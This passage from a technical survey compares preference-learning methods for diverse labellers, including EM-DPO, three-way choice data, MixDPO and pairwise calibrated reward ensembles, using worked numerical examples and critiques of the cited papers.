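- Train each copy with DPO on the whole dataset, weighting every labeller's pairs by the probability that the labeller belongs to that copy's type. Then update the estimated share of each type.

The copies have to differ slightly at the start, since identical copies would receive identical weights and never separate.

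Suppose two types of labeller are equally common and that, on each of several questions, the cautious type's copy of the model gives the cautious choice a 70% probability and the other type's copy gives it 30%. A labeller who makes one cautious choice has a 70% probability of belonging to the cautious type, and this rises to 98.6% after five cautious choices. MaxMin-RLHF would assign the labeller fully to the cautious cluster after the first choice, whereas EM-DPO would keep a probability for each type.

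The result is K language models, which a developer can offer to different users or combine. To combine them, Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret across types, plus a reverse KL penalty. Doing this exactly would require sampling from the policy throughout training with all K models in memory, so they also give a version that needs fewer computing resources. It trains a single policy with DPO on the original comparisons and repeatedly gives more weight to labellers whose types have high regret.

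The version that needs less computation can produce only the policies that DPO would learn under some weighting of the people. In the example with three answers, the two groups would need equal total weight to have equal regrets. As the first table of policies shows, DPO then gives C 62% of the time and each group gets 1.62, slightly less than the 1.70 it would get if the policy always gave C. Nearly all of the cautious group's gain over standard DPO comes from the weighting, which leaves the form of the loss unchanged.

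#### Why three answers tell more than two

In the 2025 version of their paper, Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that one comparison per person can't identify the types, however many people take part. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that people's weights on these features vary. If half of the population has weights w and the other half has −w, every comparison between two answers comes out at 50–50, as it would in a population with no preferences.

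Asking people to pick the best of three answers separates these populations. Suppose one answer advises telling the manager, one advises waiting, and one takes a middle course. They score 1, −1 and 0 for openness, and the two halves of the population give openness weights of 3 and −3.

| | Everyone indifferent | Two opposed halves |
|---|---|---|
| Any comparison of two answers | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
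| Chooses "tell" from all three | 33.3% | 47.6% |
| Chooses the middle course from all three | 33.3% | 4.7% |
| Chooses "wait" from all three | 33.3% | 47.6% |

Hardly anyone in the divided population picks the middle option, because each half prefers one of the extremes. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem from econometrics that one three-way choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, under mild conditions and with enough variation in the features. They also report better performance from training on three-way choices than on comparisons of two answers.

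The proof for pairs covers anonymous data with one comparison per person. The paper also claims that any finite number of pairwise comparisons per person isn't enough, but its example doesn't support this. A second comparison from each person would help to tell the two populations apart, as in the earlier 60–40 case. EM-DPO also uses linked comparisons to sort people, so the result is best read as a warning about datasets that drop the labeller's identity.

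Keeping an identifier creates its own privacy risk, since a long enough list of someone's choices on politics or religion reveals their views even without a name. Collecting three-way choices from anonymous people would avoid that, but each labeller would have to read more.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also points out that people who would rather answer "neither" or "it depends" must still choose when the form offers only two answers. The recorded disagreement may therefore reflect lasting differences between people, judgments that don't fit the form, or both. Fitting more preference types to such data would not by itself distinguish between these explanations.

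### One policy for the average user

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) analyses when one policy for everybody can maximise average reward. With the reverse KL penalty, the optimal policy has the familiar form, with each answer's reward averaged over all types of user. Standard DPO doesn't find this policy because it would need the average difference in reward between two answers, and the comparisons provide only the average probability that one beats the other. The logistic function relating reward differences to probabilities is curved, so the average probability doesn't determine the average difference.

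In the Pell Grant example, the information about the grant was worth 1.2 points on average. A person who valued it at 1.2 would choose an answer that included it 77% of the time. But if everyone in the mixed population follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards, that answer wins only 41.5% of comparisons. DPO fits this 41.5% win rate, so it makes the model less likely to include the information.

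*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* agrees with Siththaranjan and colleagues that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, and it examines how much information about labellers would help. It finds that even minimal information can correct the main part of the error. With feedback from every user type, a suitable loss is consistent, meaning that it converges on the optimal policy as the data grow. However, consistency is in tension with efficient use of the data, so a developer who insists on it may need many more labels.

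The paper calls the average reward the best target for a single policy. This holds if the aim is the highest total welfare and one person's rewards can be compared with another's. In the example with three answers, A has the highest average reward, so a developer with perfect information about everyone could still leave the cautious group with nothing.

### People who differ in strength of preference

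Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model how strongly people hold a preference. They replace DPO's fixed β with a probability distribution over positive values, and minimise

−log(average over β of σ(β · (log u(y_w) − log u(y_l)))).

The method learns the distribution of β together with the policy, and it needs no group labels or identifiers. Imai and colleagues tried a log-normal distribution, with 16 random draws of β for each update, and a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula.

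Because β is always positive, MixDPO's distribution over β lets people differ in how decisively they choose between two answers, but not in values that would lead them to prefer different answers. If the policy's log-ratio favours A, people with a low β pick A slightly more than half of the time and people with a high β pick it nearly always, but nobody in the model prefers B. MixDPO therefore cannot represent the opposed halves in the previous example, which had weights of 3 and −3.

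Variation in β alone also does not make the policy favour the majority less strongly. Suppose β is 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability, for an average of 0.1. The difference between the two log-ratios must then be 29 to give a predicted win rate of 90%, compared with 22 under standard DPO. For a 60–40 split with an even reference model, the odds of A against B rise from 58 to 60. Because the logistic function flattens out for large values, the lower β reduces the predicted win rate more than the higher β raises it, and the policy has to move further from the reference model to compensate.

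The loss also changes how much each pair influences training. If a label contradicts a strong prediction of the policy, MixDPO can treat the label as coming from someone with a low β. In this example, a pair with a log-ratio difference of −40 has less than half the influence it would have under standard DPO. This helps when the label is a mistake, but once a policy has learned the majority's view, MixDPO can also reduce the influence of a minority's sincere choices because it can't distinguish them from mistakes.

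Imai and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 1B on PRISM, the English part of Community Alignment, and HH-RLHF. They found that a model trained with standard DPO tended to have smaller preference margins (the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers) for education groups with few labellers. This pattern did not show up in the average over all comparisons. On PRISM, MixDPO raised the average margin across subgroups, while the average over all comparisons stayed about the same. MixDPO also improved Pythia's overall performance by 11.2 points, and the gains were largest on datasets where the fitted distribution of β was widest.

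These results show that MixDPO can be a better training objective than standard DPO, but they're weaker evidence that it represents more people. A larger margin can come from moving probabilities further on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Imai and colleagues also tested several learning rates for MixDPO's distribution of β, but used a single β of 0.1 for standard DPO.

The learned distribution is also hard to interpret, because a policy that can freely adjust its probabilities gives the same predictions if β doubles and all the log-ratios halve. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies a related way of fitting the scale, shows that variation in answer length can affect the fitted value even when the strength of preference hasn't changed. It doesn't treat the scale as a measure of labelling noise, because disagreement may reflect unclear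 tasks or legitimate differences. *The Sign Estimator* identifies the same underlying problem as Imai and colleagues, which is that standard training gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

### Several rewards without known people

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) keep several complete sets of preferences without identifying anyone. They learn an ensemble of weighted reward functions and train a separate policy for each one. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward functions that score an answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. The calibration error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

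For the 60–40 split, two rewards with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are perfectly calibrated. Three rewards with equal weights reproduce the cycle of three groups that no single reward could represent. If the system picks a policy at random for each request, using the weights as probabilities, and each policy reliably gives its favourite answer, the answers follow the 60–40 split even when β is small. The developer could instead show users every policy's answer, or let them choose a policy.

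The ensemble can be small. If k people are drawn at random and their rewards get equal weight, the expected squared error on any pair is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five rewards would bring the typical error to about 10 percentage points. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that some ensemble of a size proportional to 1/ε always achieves an error of ε. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. In practice, they add one reward model at a time and train each on the error left by the earlier ones.

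These ensembles had a lower calibration error than the best possible single deterministic reward. That is easy to achieve on divided questions, because a deterministic reward treats every preference as unanimous and so has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60–40 split. A single Bradley–Terry reward can predict the 60% exactly, but the ensemble has the advantage of also preserving the split when the rewards are turned into policies.

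Without identifiers, the data don't show whether the people who hold one view also hold another. Suppose 60% of people favour openness on one prompt and 60% favour religious advice on another. The same people might hold both views, or the overlap might be as small as 20% of the population, and a calibrated ensemble could assume either. One of its policies might combine views that hardly anyone shares. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any ensemble that matches the vote shares. They need several labels per pair to estimate those shares, and with three labellers a 60–40 split can appear only as 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

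They also offer a way to remove extreme rewards, which they define by how often a reward disagrees with a randomly chosen person. They prove that removing them needn't ruin the calibration. But an unusual reward can disagree with people often without being harmful, so the developer would still have to judge which views to exclude.

#### A reward for each person

Personalisation goes further by giving each user their own set of weights, as in the model Kang analyses. Storing a short list of weights for each user takes far less space than storing a separate language model for each. When Kang's diversity condition holds, each tenfold reduction in expected loss takes the same number of extra comparisons, rather than ten times as many comparisons. Kang assumes that the system knows which user made each choice.

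Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues argue for keeping their ensembles small partly because extreme personalisation can create echo chambers. A person who always hears the case for caution might be worse informed, even if every answer satisfies them.

### Combining these methods with another divergence

Most of these methods would work with a different penalty. In group-robust DPO, EM-DPO and MixDPO, a developer could replace the logarithm of u with the slope f'(u) from f-DPO. EM-DPO's regret formula would need the same replacement. Ramesh and colleagues have already swapped DPO's loss for IPO's, but they kept the reverse KL. MaxMin-RLHF would be harder to change because it uses PPO, which Wang and colleagues found unstable with forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties. Pairwise calibration depends only on how the rewards rank answers, so each policy in the ensemble could use any divergence.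 None of the experiments described above tested such a combination.

The example with three answers suggests how much each change might contribute. Under standard DPO, the cautious group's average reward is 0.53. Replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL at the same β raises it to 0.63. Keeping the reverse KL but giving the two groups equal weight raises it to 1.62, and combining equal weights with the forward KL also gives 1.62.
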